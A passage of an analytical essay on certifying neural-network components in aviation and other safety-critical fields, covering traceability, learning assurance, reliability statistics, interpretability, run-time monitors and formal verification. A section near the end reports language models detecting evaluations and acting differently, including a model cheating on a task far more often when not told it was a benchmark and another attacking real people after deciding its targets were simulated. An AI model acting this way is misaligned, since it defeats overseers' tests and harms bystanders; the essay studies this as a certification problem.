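If all six premises hold, the software does what its requirements specify and nothing else. This argument isn't a proof, because engineers sometimes forget requirements. The last premise usually goes unstated, but the argument needs it. It is reasonable for ordinary code, because a line that compares a height with 300 gives the same result for 150 metres and 151 metres.

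If a neural network that finds runways replaces the code, testers can still run requirement-based tests. The high-level requirement can still be "find the runway", but nobody can define a runway in terms of pixel values, which is why the maker trained a model.

A learned model has no low-level requirements. According to the FAA, conventional techniques "assume that a designer can explain every aspect of the system design". The FAA says the designer of a learned model can't derive requirements that directly describe the implementation, so requirements can't be traced to the code. The only low-level description is the network itself, perhaps thousands of weights used in basic arithmetic, and a reviewer has nothing to compare those weights with.

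In the small learned alarm from earlier, the second internal quantity, *v*, raises the sink rate needed for an alarm at 300 metres from about 8.2 to 8.8 metres a second. In conventional software, an unrequested adjustment like this would be extraneous code. The maker can't simply delete it from the learned alarm, because no other parameter traces to a requirement either.

Full coverage is still easy to reach. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that one test case can produce 100% coverage, because a network passes every input through much the same multiplications and additions. Two inputs were enough to cover the learned alarm, but full coverage did not reveal that the alarm sounds on a normal landing. At 50 metres and 3.5 metres a second, an ordinary descent for an airliner about to land, *u* is 0.85, *v* is zero and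 the score is 0.69, which sets off the alarm.

A large network's response can change sharply between two nearly identical images, and no line of code marks where the change occurs. This undermines failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways a component can fail and work out the consequences. The FAA warns that a learned model's anomalous behaviour may not be identifiable.

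The rationale for structural coverage therefore does not apply to the learned part of a system. Structural coverage remains useful for the ordinary code around the model, such as the code that loads the parameters.

### Why determinism does not help

The learned alarm always gives the same output for the same input, yet its 1.7 cannot be traced to any requirement. Zietsman's explanation, that traceability breaks down because it assumes deterministic outputs, therefore seems wrong. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for aircraft and avionics companies, describe the outputs of learned models as "neither random nor unpredictable".

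Software can also be both random and fully traceable. Some communication equipment waits for a random time before resending a message, so that two transmitters do not keep sending at the same time. A requirement specifies the random delay, and a reviewer can find the code that produces it.

Training usually starts from random parameters, so two runs on the same data can produce different models. A maker deals with this by freezing one model and certifying it.

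Zietsman proposes applying aviation's discipline to the documents that govern an AI system, such as a language model's standing instructions, because documents stay fixed. That may well improve the instructions, but it would not show that the model follows them.

### Learning assurance

EASA's substitute is learning assurance. Aviation Today (2021) quoted the agency's original reasoning that assurance should shift to whether the data are correct, complete and representative, and to the learning and its verification. The maker must show that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the model meets its requirements at a stated level of performance and handles inputs that were not in its training data.

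Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements going down to code on one side and tests coming back up on the other. The draft industry standard, ED-324, joins two Vs into a W. For the runway camera, the process would run roughly as follows:

1. Engineers state the model's task, its operational design domain and the performance it needs.
2. They collect and label images, check them, and divide them into sets for training, validation and testing.
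3. They train the model and choose a final version.
4. They verify that version on the test images.
5. They write an exact description of the finished model, covering every operation and parameter.
6. Programmers implement the description on the aircraft's computer under DO-178C.
7. Engineers check that the implemented model still performs as the trained one did, and then test the whole system.

The description in step 5 joins the two Vs. It makes "multiply by 1.7" a requirement, so a reviewer can trace code to it in the ordinary way. The trace stops there, because nothing connects the 1.7 to the task in step 1. Learning assurance thus confines the gap in traceability to the first V, where evidence about data and performance has to substitute for the missing trace.

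The second V can be verified reliably without anyone understanding what the model has learned. Computers round numbers differently, so the model on the aircraft may not match the trained one exactly. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) shows how to calculate how much difference is acceptable. Suppose the model estimates the distance to the runway and may be wrong by at most 50 metres. If the trained model's largest error on the test images is 42 metres, the aircraft's copy may differ from it by up to 8 metres on any of those images, because the combined error would still be at most 50 metres. Valot and colleagues tried their method on industrial models and found that the copies could keep the required properties even at reduced numerical precision.

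Evidence for the first V is weaker. EASA asks for documented data quality, including completeness, accuracy and correct labels, and for records that connect each version of the model with its raw data and training runs. With these, an engineer who finds a fault can discover, for example, that a contractor mislabelled a batch of images. This is a different kind of traceability, because it shows where the 1.7 came from but not what it is for.

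EASA also wants a quantified bound on how well the model generalises, which means how far its performance carries over to new inputs. A standard result from learning theory shows why this is difficult. Suppose the maker picks one model out of *N* possible ones by training on *n* independent examples. Then, with 95% confidence, the error rate on new examples from the same source exceeds the error rate on the training examples by at most

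√((ln *N* + ln 20) / 2*n*)

The learned alarm has nine parameters. Stored as 32-bit numbers, they allow 2²⁸⁸ possible models, so ln *N* is about 200. With 5,000 recorded approaches, the bound is about 0.14, or 14 percentage points, which is loose but still meaningful. For a runway network with a million parameters and 100,000 images, the bound is more than 1,000 percentage points, which guarantees nothing. Tighter bounds exist, but for large networks they are often still too loose to be useful. EASA's MLEAP research project looked for practical ways to meet this objective. In practice, developers rely heavily on test images that they kept out of training. How much such tests can show about rare failures is a separate problem.

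Robustness evidence covers small disturbances, such as noise or a dirty lens, and unusual conditions. EASA also requires development explainability, meaning technical information that lets engineers, certifiers and investigators examine the model's behaviour. One method is a heatmap of the pixels that most influenced an output. This can show that the runway influenced the output for one image, but not what rule the model applied. EASA accepts that full insight may not be achievable, and in that case expects other safety measures to cover the remaining risk.

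Traceability has to rely heavily on the operational design domain. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blogger's guide to the opening chapters of EASA's Proposed Issue 03, reports that the agency calls the declared domain a "proxy" for traceability. That seems generous, because knowing that an image lay within the declared conditions does not explain the output or show that it was right. Developers have also had little help in defining the domain. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, proposes a method because EASA's guidelines do not provide one.

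### The two highest levels

EASA's 2024 concept paper made learning assurance the basis for approval but initially excluded applications with learned components at level A or B. It also did not allow a maker to claim a lower level just because the model was a small part of a larger system.

The refusal appears to stand. According to SAE International and EUROCAE, in August 2025 the draft of ED-324 went no higher than level C and covered only models trained in advance on labelled examples. If the safety assessment calls for a higher level, the maker can't use the standard. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the joint committee, which includes the regulators, had not agreed on initial guidance for levels A and B. Neither EASA's summary of its 2025 regulatory proposal nor its June 2026 announcement of Proposed Issue 03 mentions any relaxation at these levels.

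Proposed Issue 03 may let some products avoid this limit. According to mefby, EASA would allow a reduction of one level for an AI system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall, except where a failure could be catastrophic. If so, a function that would normally need level B might qualify at level C, and a learned model could perform it. This is an inference from a secondhand account, but the change would be considerable because approval would depend partly on the system's safety benefits instead of on stronger evidence about the model.

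The clearest precedent so far is at level D, where the FAA agreed a method of compliance with the avionics company Collins Aerospace for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins supplied its network design, operating domain, training data and test results. The network replaces a conventional algorithm that needs much more computing power, so engineers should be able to calculate the right answer for almost any input and compare it with the network's output. Engineers have no such reference for a runway detector, so the Collins case is a weak guide to harder cases.

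### Whether good data show what a model learned

One objection to learning assurance is that a maker can manage its data impeccably and still not know what the model learned from them. Suppose every airport in the runway images has approach lights, the rows of lamps before the runway, and the model has learned to detect these lights instead of the runway. The labels are correct, the images cover every listed condition, and the test images come from similar airports, so the model passes. At an airport without approach lights, it may miss the runway or mistake a lit road for one.

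The FAA has a related complaint that ED-324 concentrates on the development process when it should evaluate the finished model. Bezzecchi and colleagues list the characteristics the agency wants makers to measure, including precision, expected error, confidence and sensitivity to small changes in the input. These measurements would be valuable, but they might not expose the lamps either. In this scheme, "unintended behaviour" means the model's output for inputs outside its operational design domain. That is narrower than the meaning in DO-178C, and an airfield without approach lights could fall within the domain because nobody listed lights as a parameter.

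Defenders of learning assurance can reply that the maker has to test generalisation and robustness as well as manage data. Conventional assurance also depends heavily on process. What a model has learned arguably doesn't matter if its performance stays within limits throughout its domain. SAE International and EUROCAE come close to this view when they treat safety in machine learning in terms of performance thresholds and acceptable error.

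The reply works to the extent that the engineers have described the domain correctly. A reviewer reading the code of a hand-written runway detector would see that it was looking for lamps, without having to think of airfields that lack them. Nothing in learning assurance reliably replaces that review. At levels C and D, where the consequences of a failure are limited, the new evidence is probably good enough, and traceability carries over in this altered form. EASA is right to refuse at levels A and B, because the need to rule out unintended functions is greatest there and nobody can yet produce the evidence.

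### Technical documentation under the AI Act

Article 11 of the AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to write technical documentation before the system goes on sale and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the contents, which include the intended purpose, the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the origin and labelling of the training data, the human oversight measures, planned changes, and signed and dated test reports.

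This is closer to learning assurance than to DO-178C. The maker of the wrist X-ray product would have to explain why it chose a certain kind of network and where its images came from, but it would not have to trace each parameter to a requirement or measure structural coverage. Annex IV does ask for the "relevance of the different parameters", but nobody could state the relevance of each one in a network with millions of them. Presumably regulators will accept a description of the main inputs and settings.

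The maker can therefore produce everything on the list for an opaque model, and the documentation duty carries over to learned models almost unchanged. However, the documents establish less than they do under DO-178C, which uses them as steps in an argument that the software has no unintended functions. A complete Annex IV file could describe the runway model accurately without mentioning lamps. The Act also has nothing like DO-178C's levels A to E. Annex IV sets one list for all high-risk systems, with a simplified form for small companies, and leaves the depth of the evidence largely to standards and to whoever assesses the product.

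### Interpretability research

Engineers could trace requirements to a network's parameters if they could read those parameters and say what each part does. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability are trying to do this, mostly with language models.

In March 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced some of the steps one of its models took to produce particular answers. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model formed an internal representation of Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced that representation with one for California, the answer became "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the model used this step to reach its answer. The researchers could explain the model's answers satisfactorily for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations left out part of the computation.

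In November 2025, OpenAI researchers tried to make models easier to interpret by training small language models with most of their parameters forced to zero. They found compact circuits for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the correct type of quotation mark. A circuit could still do its task after the researchers disabled the rest of the network, and the model failed at the task without it. This evidence is closer to what a certifier needs, but the models were far less capable than current ones, and a circuit for one task does not explain everything else the network does.

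Certification needs a claim about the whole model. Finding the route through Texas shows that one mechanism exists, but it does not rule out another that takes over on different inputs. Interpretability is therefore much more limited as evidence for approving a model than as evidence for rejecting it. An engineer who suspects that the runway model relies on lamps could look for a lamp detector inside it. Finding one would be reason enough to reject the model, but failing to find one would be only weak evidence that the model does not rely on lamps.

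Before a certifier could rely on a clean result, someone would have to measure how often the method misses real faults. Researchers can do this by planting faults. In another 2025 experiment, Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, using several techniques including interpretability. The fourth, which had no access to the model's parameters or training data, did not. A miss rate estimated from four teams and one planted fault is much too uncertain to support approval at level A.

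## Reliability figures and what testing can show

If the development process can't rule out unintended behaviour, a maker could instead run the finished model for a long time and count its failures. Whether this works depends mostly on how many failures the regulator will tolerate.

### One failure in a billion flight hours

Aviation rules require any failure that would cause a crash to be "extremely improbable". Regulators read this as an average probability of no more than one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour. They derived this figure from old accident records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours. Aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of these accidents. Regulators assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the risk from aircraft systems equally among them.

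The target is less strict than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a system that just meets the target still has about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once. Each aircraft has many such systems, so the chance that at least one of them fails is higher.

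Engineers measure how often individual parts fail and calculate the failure rate of the whole system from that, rather than testing hardware for a billion hours. Suppose an aircraft has three altitude sensors, each of which fails about once in 1,000 hours, and the crew lose their altitude reading only if all three fail in the same hour. If the failures are independent, the probability of this happening in a given hour is 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a billion. A few thousand hours on a test bench can support the failure rate for one sensor used in this calculation.

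Multiplying failure probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, calls independence a reasonable assumption for hardware in separate housings with separate power supplies and good shielding, but adds that nobody can prove it.

Software doesn't wear out, so if a program gives a wrong answer, the fault was there from the start. Three copies of the program will give the same wrong answer at the same moment, so multiplying their failure rates would be meaningless. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains that aviation's software guidelines therefore intentionally avoid failure probabilities and use assurance levels instead.

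### How much testing a claim needs

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for *n* hours without failing is e^(−λ*n*). The 95% upper bound on λ is the rate at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening, which gives

λ = ln 20 / *n* ≈ 3/*n*

To claim one failure in a billion hours, a maker therefore needs about three billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years. Aviation's targets for less severe failures are easier to reach:

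| Worst effect of a failure | Permitted rate per flight hour | Failure-free testing needed | With 100 copies running at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 4 months | 30 hours |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 34 years | 4 months |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 3,400 years | 34 years |
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 340,000 years | 3,400 years |

Test programmes are practical only up to about the "major" severity level. The draft standard ED-324 also stops there, although the committee may not have chosen that limit for this reason.

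One failure during the test raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. If the maker then repairs the fault, the count should, strictly speaking, start again, because the repair may introduce a new fault.

Butler and Finelli examined two shortcuts. One is to extrapolate from how much a program improves as programmers remove faults. In an experiment they cite, the probability that a program failed on a given input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, and finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

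The other shortcut, testing faster than real time, works for software that acts rarely. If a program handles one input a month and a tester can check each input in a tenth of a second, 16 days would be enough. But flight control software handles ten or more inputs every second, and checking an output often takes longer than producing it.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by asking what a rational observer should believe. If a program runs for 1,000 hours without failure, an observer with no prior opinion should give it an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure. The test can justify expecting a million failure-free hours only if the observer more or less expected that before the test.

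That belief would have to come from how the maker developed the program, but a good record with earlier products is weak evidence too. If all ten products made with a method have been reliable enough, the same reasoning gives about an 8% chance that the eleventh will not be. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that nobody had a way to validate such extreme reliability in complex software.

### Why learned models have a harder problem

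Regulators let airliners depend on complex software, and the results have been good. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites a record of no commercial crashes attributed to a failure of software certified under the DO-178 standards. That record leaves out crashes in which the software did what its requirements specified but the requirements were wrong. This happened in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, when software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading.

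*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), a follow-up to their 1993 paper, explains what process evidence can show. Good practice aims to avoid and remove faults, so it is evidence that a program may have none. A program without faults never fails, however little testing it has had. Process evidence therefore gives a reason to expect very few failures, though it doesn't establish any particular failure rate.

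The maker of a learned model usually can't make that argument. If the runway model misses one runway in 1,000 on the test images, the maker knows it is imperfect and has to show how often it will fail in service. The learned part also lacks the requirements-based review that might otherwise justify confidence beyond the test results. A learned model therefore depends more on statistics than ordinary software does, even for very low failure rates, which are the hardest to establish statistically.

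Pai expects regulators to require numerical targets for learned components in addition to assurance levels. One of his examples is a camera system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. A missed warning counts as minor because the pilots are also looking out. He divides the permitted failure rate among the possible causes and arrives at a target of 2 missed signs in 10,000 for the learned component. By the 3/*n* rule, a maker could support that figure with 15,000 separate encounters and no misses, which would require a lot of taxiing but is possible.

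### An eye-screening device that misses one case in eight

Medical regulators accept error rates of several per cent or more because they weigh a device's mistakes against its benefit to patients who might otherwise get no diagnosis. In April 2018, the FDA authorised its first autonomous AI diagnostic system, IDx-DR, through the De Novo route. The system examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, and gives a result without a doctor interpreting the images.

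Michael Abràmoff, the company's founder, and colleagues ran the pivotal trial, the main study supporting the application. They enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten American primary care sites. Ordinary clinic staff operated the camera after four hours of training. An independent reading centre in Wisconsin graded more detailed images of the same eyes, and the researchers compared the device's results with those grades. Their preset goals were 85% sensitivity (the share of diseased patients the device finds) and 82.5% specificity (the share of other patients it correctly clears).

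Of the 819 patients with complete results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy. The device found 173 of them, or 87.4%, and correctly cleared 556 of the other 621, or 89.5%. The researchers had deliberately recruited extra high-risk patients, and adjusting for this gave the published figures of 87.2% and 90.7%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from about 82% to 91%, so the true sensitivity could have been slightly below the goal.

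The device missed about one diseased patient in eight. That miss rate would be unacceptable for an altitude display, but it is defensible here because the disease usually develops slowly, patients who test negative should be tested again in a year, and many people with diabetes skip the specialist eye examination. A false alarm usually leads to a visit to a specialist.

This trial produced the kind of evidence that transfers well to learned models. A few hundred patients were enough to measure the error rate to within several percentage points, and nobody had to explain the network. Statistical evidence transfers poorly to functions whose tolerated failure rate is very low, because the maker would have to test an impossible number of cases. How well it transfers therefore depends on the tolerated failure rate rather than the industry. A medical device that could kill a patient through one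 wrong output would face much the same problem as a flight control system.

### What a test figure assumes

Even a large, clean test supports a failure rate only if the test cases resemble the conditions of use. Pai defines a model's failure probability as the total probability of the inputs it gets wrong, so the figure depends on the inputs as well as the model. Suppose the runway model misses 1% of runways in clear weather and 20% in snow. If 2% of the test images show snow, the measured miss rate is about 1.4%. For an airline that meets snow on 30% of its approaches, the same model misses 6.7%. Littlewood and Strigini similarly warned in 1993 that nobody could then use an ordinary program's reliability in one environment to predict its reliability in another.

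By 2011 they thought faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. They now doubted whether the simulator and the program that checks the answers could be trusted.

The test cases also have to be independent. If 100,000 images come from 50 landings, the sample is in some respects closer to 50 cases than to 100,000. If no failures occur, the 3/*n* rule then gives an upper bound on the failure rate nearer 6% than 0.003%.

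Pai's sign detector shows how much can depend on whether a model's misses are independent. The system looks at 12 successive images before deciding whether there is a sign. Suppose it reports a sign only if the model detects one in at least six of them. If the model misses 12% of images and the misses are independent, the system overlooks about 1.6 signs in 10,000, which meets the target. But a sign half covered by snow is covered in all 12 images, so the model may miss it every time. If the misses always occur together, the system overlooks 12% of signs, which is 600 times the target.

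Using several different programs or models does not remove the problem. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers wrote 27 versions of the same program. The researchers ran the versions on a million inputs and found that they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini offer the plausible explanation that some inputs are harder than others. Two runway models from different companies may well both perform poorly on the same snow-covered runway, especially if they were trained on similar images.

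A failure rate also applies only when nobody is trying to cause failures. If a model fails on one input in a million, an attacker who finds that input can use it every time. For example, someone could alter the markings near a runway so that a camera system misreads them. Aviation handles deliberate attacks through separate security rules, which is sensible for equipment that few people can reach. Leaving attacks out of the figures for a public chatbot is much less sensible, because its users try to trick it every day.

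### Models that recognise a test

Testers normally assume that a product behaves the same way in a test as in service. This assumption is safe for the wrist X-ray model, which cannot consider why someone has shown it an image, but not for large language models, which can reason about their situation and have learned from a lot of text about AI testing.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published new evidence of this in December 2026 in a technical report and the accompanying *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model reliably pursues the goals its developers intended, in 96% of cases. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the same figure.

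The 96% is easy to overinterpret, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without being sure, and even being sure doesn't necessarily change what it does. It would also help to know how often the model has the same thought during real work. However, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found that two earlier Claude models could distinguish evaluations from deployment.

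Certifiers mainly need to know whether a system behaves differently when it recognises a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic measures how often Mythos 5.2 recognises a test but gives little or no estimate of how this affects its behaviour. The complaint seems fair. Anthropic's reviewers found that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the audit transcripts they scored, but that figure doesn't show whether the choices became better or worse.

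A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task on which it could cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The previous version's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results very tentative, and they come from a single task. But if a certifier had measured 7% and the model had then cheated in 34% of attempts in service, the real rate would have been about five times the certified one.

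Believing that a situation is a test can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. A certifier therefore can't correct the test results by adding a fixed safety margin, because the error could go in either direction. More tests of the same kind don't help either, since they only measure the model's behaviour under test more precisely.

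For several years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected an official emissions test from signs such as the steering position, the speed and the length of the drive. The cars ran their full emissions controls during the test, but on the road some of them emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. As with a language model that recognises an evaluation, the results were accurate for the test but misleading about normal use.

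The comparison with Volkswagen fails on intent. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to cheat, so investigators could find the relevant code and prosecutors could charge the people responsible. A language model can learn to recognise tests during training without anyone programming it to, so its maker may unknowingly submit misleading results. The problem is also harder to remedy in language models. Researchers exposed the Volkswagen cars by driving them on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board, where the software behaved as it did for any customer. Testers can make a language model's evaluation more realistic, but a more capable model may still recognise it.

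### Statistical certification

Levy and Perl want to base approval on measured failure rates. They complain that the EU AI Act and similar frameworks require risk to be acceptable but don't give a number for it. Under their proposal, a public authority first sets the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs to which it applies. An assessor then uses two existing statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to calculate an upper bound on the model's failure rate without access to its parameters.

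For an image model, the assessment would go roughly as follows:

1. The assessor picks images at random from a category, such as "runway visible".
2. For each image that the model classifies correctly, RoMA makes many slightly altered copies, with every alteration below a set size.
3. It records the model's highest confidence in any wrong answer for each copy.
4. It checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and applies a mathematical transformation if they don't.
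5. It uses the curve to estimate how often a random alteration would produce a wrong answer.
6. gRoMA averages the estimates over all the images and adds a margin for sampling error.

Separating the two stages is an improvement because how much risk the public should accept is a political decision, and a maker shouldn't settle it quietly by choosing its own pass mark. The second stage is much less convincing for rare failures.

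The main weakness is the assumption that the scores follow a normal distribution. With 1,000 altered copies of an image, the most extreme score will usually lie a little over three standard deviations from the average. A one-in-a-billion event lies about six standard deviations out, where the assessor has no data. Checking that the scores look normal near the average provides very little evidence about that region. Estimating the probability of such rare events from these scores is the kind of extrapolation that Butler and Finelli warned against. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the normality assumption does not always hold, and give language models faced with random typing errors as an example.

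The evidence for RoMA's accuracy comes from small collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons, for which researchers could calculate the exact answer. RoMA's estimates differed from it by less than 1%. If this means one percentage point, the error could be up to ten million times the rate aviation permits for catastrophic failures.

The sampling margin in step 6 is also a problem. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which requires about 1.5/*t*² independent images for a margin of *t* at 95% confidence. A margin of one percentage point needs about 15,000 images, but a margin of one in a billion needs about 1.5 × 10¹⁸, far more than the 3/*n* rule requires.

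The method also tests only one aspect of safety, whether small random changes alter answers that were originally correct, so a maker would also have to report the model's ordinary error rate. Levy and Perl state that the method does not cover deliberate attacks. It also cannot detect that a language model behaves differently under assessment, because the assessor sees only the answers the model gives during the assessment.

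A certificate of this kind could still be useful for a narrow image model where the authority tolerates an error rate of a few per cent, if the assessor tests the model on images from real conditions of use. Eye screening would be a reasonable place to try it. Such a certificate would not justify approving a learned model for a function whose failure could crash an aircraft.

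## Limiting a component whose workings cannot be explained

A maker that can neither explain a learned component nor test it for long enough can instead limit from outside how much harm the component can do. The certifier then has to understand the limit, but not most of how the component works.

Two radiotherapy machines, the Therac-20 and the Therac-25, show why limiting a component can work even when its faults are unknown. They shared a software fault. The Therac-20 had separate hardware interlocks that cut off the beam when its settings were unsafe, so the fault blew fuses but did not injure anyone, even though nobody knew it was there. The Therac-25 relied on software for the same protection, and between 1985 and 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died.

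### Run-time monitors

A run-time monitor is a simpler, verified component that checks another component in operation and takes over if that component crosses a limit. The US Air Force's F-16 has had one since 2014. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the monitor rolls it upright and pulls up. The monitor has no information about why the aircraft is diving, but it has saved pilots who had passed out.

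For an aircraft with a learned autopilot, a monitor could work like this:

1. It reads the height above the ground and the sink rate from sensors that the network can't influence.
2. It calculates how much height the aircraft would lose if the fallback took over now.
3. It disconnects the network if waiting until the next check could leave too little height, even with the network commanding the steepest possible descent in the meantime.
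4. The fallback, an ordinary program with traceable requirements, levels the wings and climbs.
5. The network gets control back only when the aircraft is well clear of the limit, because otherwise the two could keep switching.

The monitor has to leave time to recover. An aircraft that is sinking at *w* metres per second, takes *t* seconds to respond and then pulls up with an acceleration of *a* loses this much height:

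*wt* + *w*²/2*a*

If an aircraft starts to recover after a 2-second delay and then accelerates upward at 5 metres per second squared, it loses 80 metres from a sink rate of 20 metres per second and 240 metres from a sink rate of 40. A fixed minimum height would therefore be too low for a fast descent or needlessly high for a slow one. The monitor also needs a margin for rising ground and sensor errors, but with too much margin it keeps interrupting safe flights.

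A monitor could also make the reliability target easier to reach. Suppose the network gives a dangerous command at most once in 10,000 hours, and the monitor and fallback fail to deal with one such command in 100,000. The system would then crash at most once in a billion hours. The maker could support the network's figure with 30,000 failure-free hours instead of three billion. Multiplying the two rates is valid only if whatever makes the network give a dangerous command does not also disable the monitor.

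Run-time monitoring of learned components is still partly a research topic. The US report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) assessed it along with other ways of reducing risk and recommended more research on real-time monitoring. A pilot can also serve as the fallback, but EASA warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

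### Dissimilar redundancy

Engineers can also give the same job to components that differ in design and compare their outputs. The Airbus A320 has two types of flight-control computer, with different processors and software, so a single design fault is unlikely to disable both.

Two neural networks with different designs can still fail on the same inputs if they learned from similar data. Suppose two runway detectors each miss 0.2% of runways in clear weather and 40% in snow, and 2% of approaches are in snow. Each then misses about 1% overall. If their misses were independent overall, both would miss the runway on about one approach in 10,000. But because both do much worse in snow, they would both miss it on about 32 in 10,000, nearly all in snow, even if their misses were independent within each kind of weather. If they always missed the same runways in snow, the figure would rise to about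 80.

Comparing components is more useful when they sense different things. An aircraft could compare a camera-based estimate of the runway's position with a radio landing beam, and abandon the landing if the two disagree by more than a set distance. With only two sources, the comparison can't show which one is wrong, so the aircraft needs a safe response to any disagreement. A third source would allow a vote, but two networks with the same weakness can outvote a correct radio signal. The comparison is also impossible at airports without a landing beam, where the camera is most valuable.

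### Formal verification

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a component has a stated property for every input in a stated range. The learned sink-rate alarm is small enough to verify by hand. One property to check is that it sounds whenever the aircraft is no higher than 300 metres and sinking at 10 to 20 metres a second.

Over that whole range, *u* is at least 1.8 and *v* is at most 4.5, so the score is at least 1.4 × 1.8 − 0.6 × 4.5 − 0.5 = −0.68. The alarm requires a score above zero, so this bound does not show whether the score is always high enough. The bound is too pessimistic because it combines the lowest *u*, which occurs at 10 metres a second, with the highest *v*, which occurs at 20.

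Splitting the range at 15 metres a second helps. In the slower half, *v* is at most 3.0 and the score is at least 0.22. In the faster half, *u* is at least 5.8 and the score is at least 4.92. The alarm therefore sounds for every input in the range, including those nobody has tested. The leading tools work in much the same way, with tighter bounds (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*). They keep splitting until they prove the property, find a counterexample or run out of time.

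The best-known application is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its developers had stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft computers. As a possible replacement, researchers trained 45 networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes the distance to another aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores five options: carry on, turn weakly left or right, or turn strongly left or right. Each has 300 internal units like *u* and *v*, and about 13,000 parameters.

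Each unit can be zero or positive, so a naive proof might have to consider 2³⁰⁰ cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, introduced a method that splits cases only when it has to. In about eight hours of computing, they proved that none of the 42 networks they checked ever advises a drone to carry on when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and flying towards it.

In this guarantee, "close" means 1,500 to 1,800 feet apart, with both aircraft flying at more than 290 metres a second. They would reach each other in less than a second, too soon for a turn to help. A useful guarantee would need many more properties, covering encounters that begin much earlier.

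Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. Five proof attempts, on two of the properties, ran out of time. Another found a real error, an input for which a network's advice differed from the table's. A different property failed on 35 networks, but the behaviour turned out to be acceptable. A certifier therefore has to check both that the proofs are sound and that the properties are the right ones.

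Verification has since become much faster. Researchers compare their tools in an annual competition, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) summarises the latest edition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the previous edition, which set a limit of 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu problem, although some had originally taken days. The largest network in that edition had 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network.

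That comparison exaggerates the progress, because the questions about large networks are usually much narrower. For the 138-million-parameter image classifier, the tools had to determine whether small changes to a picture, sometimes to a single pixel, could alter the label. *Veriphi* (2026) reports a similar check on a model with 106 million parameters that plans cargo logistics for Airbus. The check proved that the model tolerates 5% changes to its inputs on four of ten sample problems. Such a proof shows that an answer is stable, but the answer may still be wrong. Stability is often all that anyone can prove about a neural network that finds runways in camera images.

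Computing resources are another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin reduced the peak memory needed for some networks by more than a third by spreading the parameters over two processors, but the worst-case running time still grows exponentially with the size of the network. The tools can also be wrong. Three of the seven in the 2025 competition gave a total of 62 incorrect or unsupported answers, most of them from a tool that relies on sampling. Kaulen and colleagues would eventually like every tool to output a proof that others can check, and a certifier would probably want this too.

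### Safety nets

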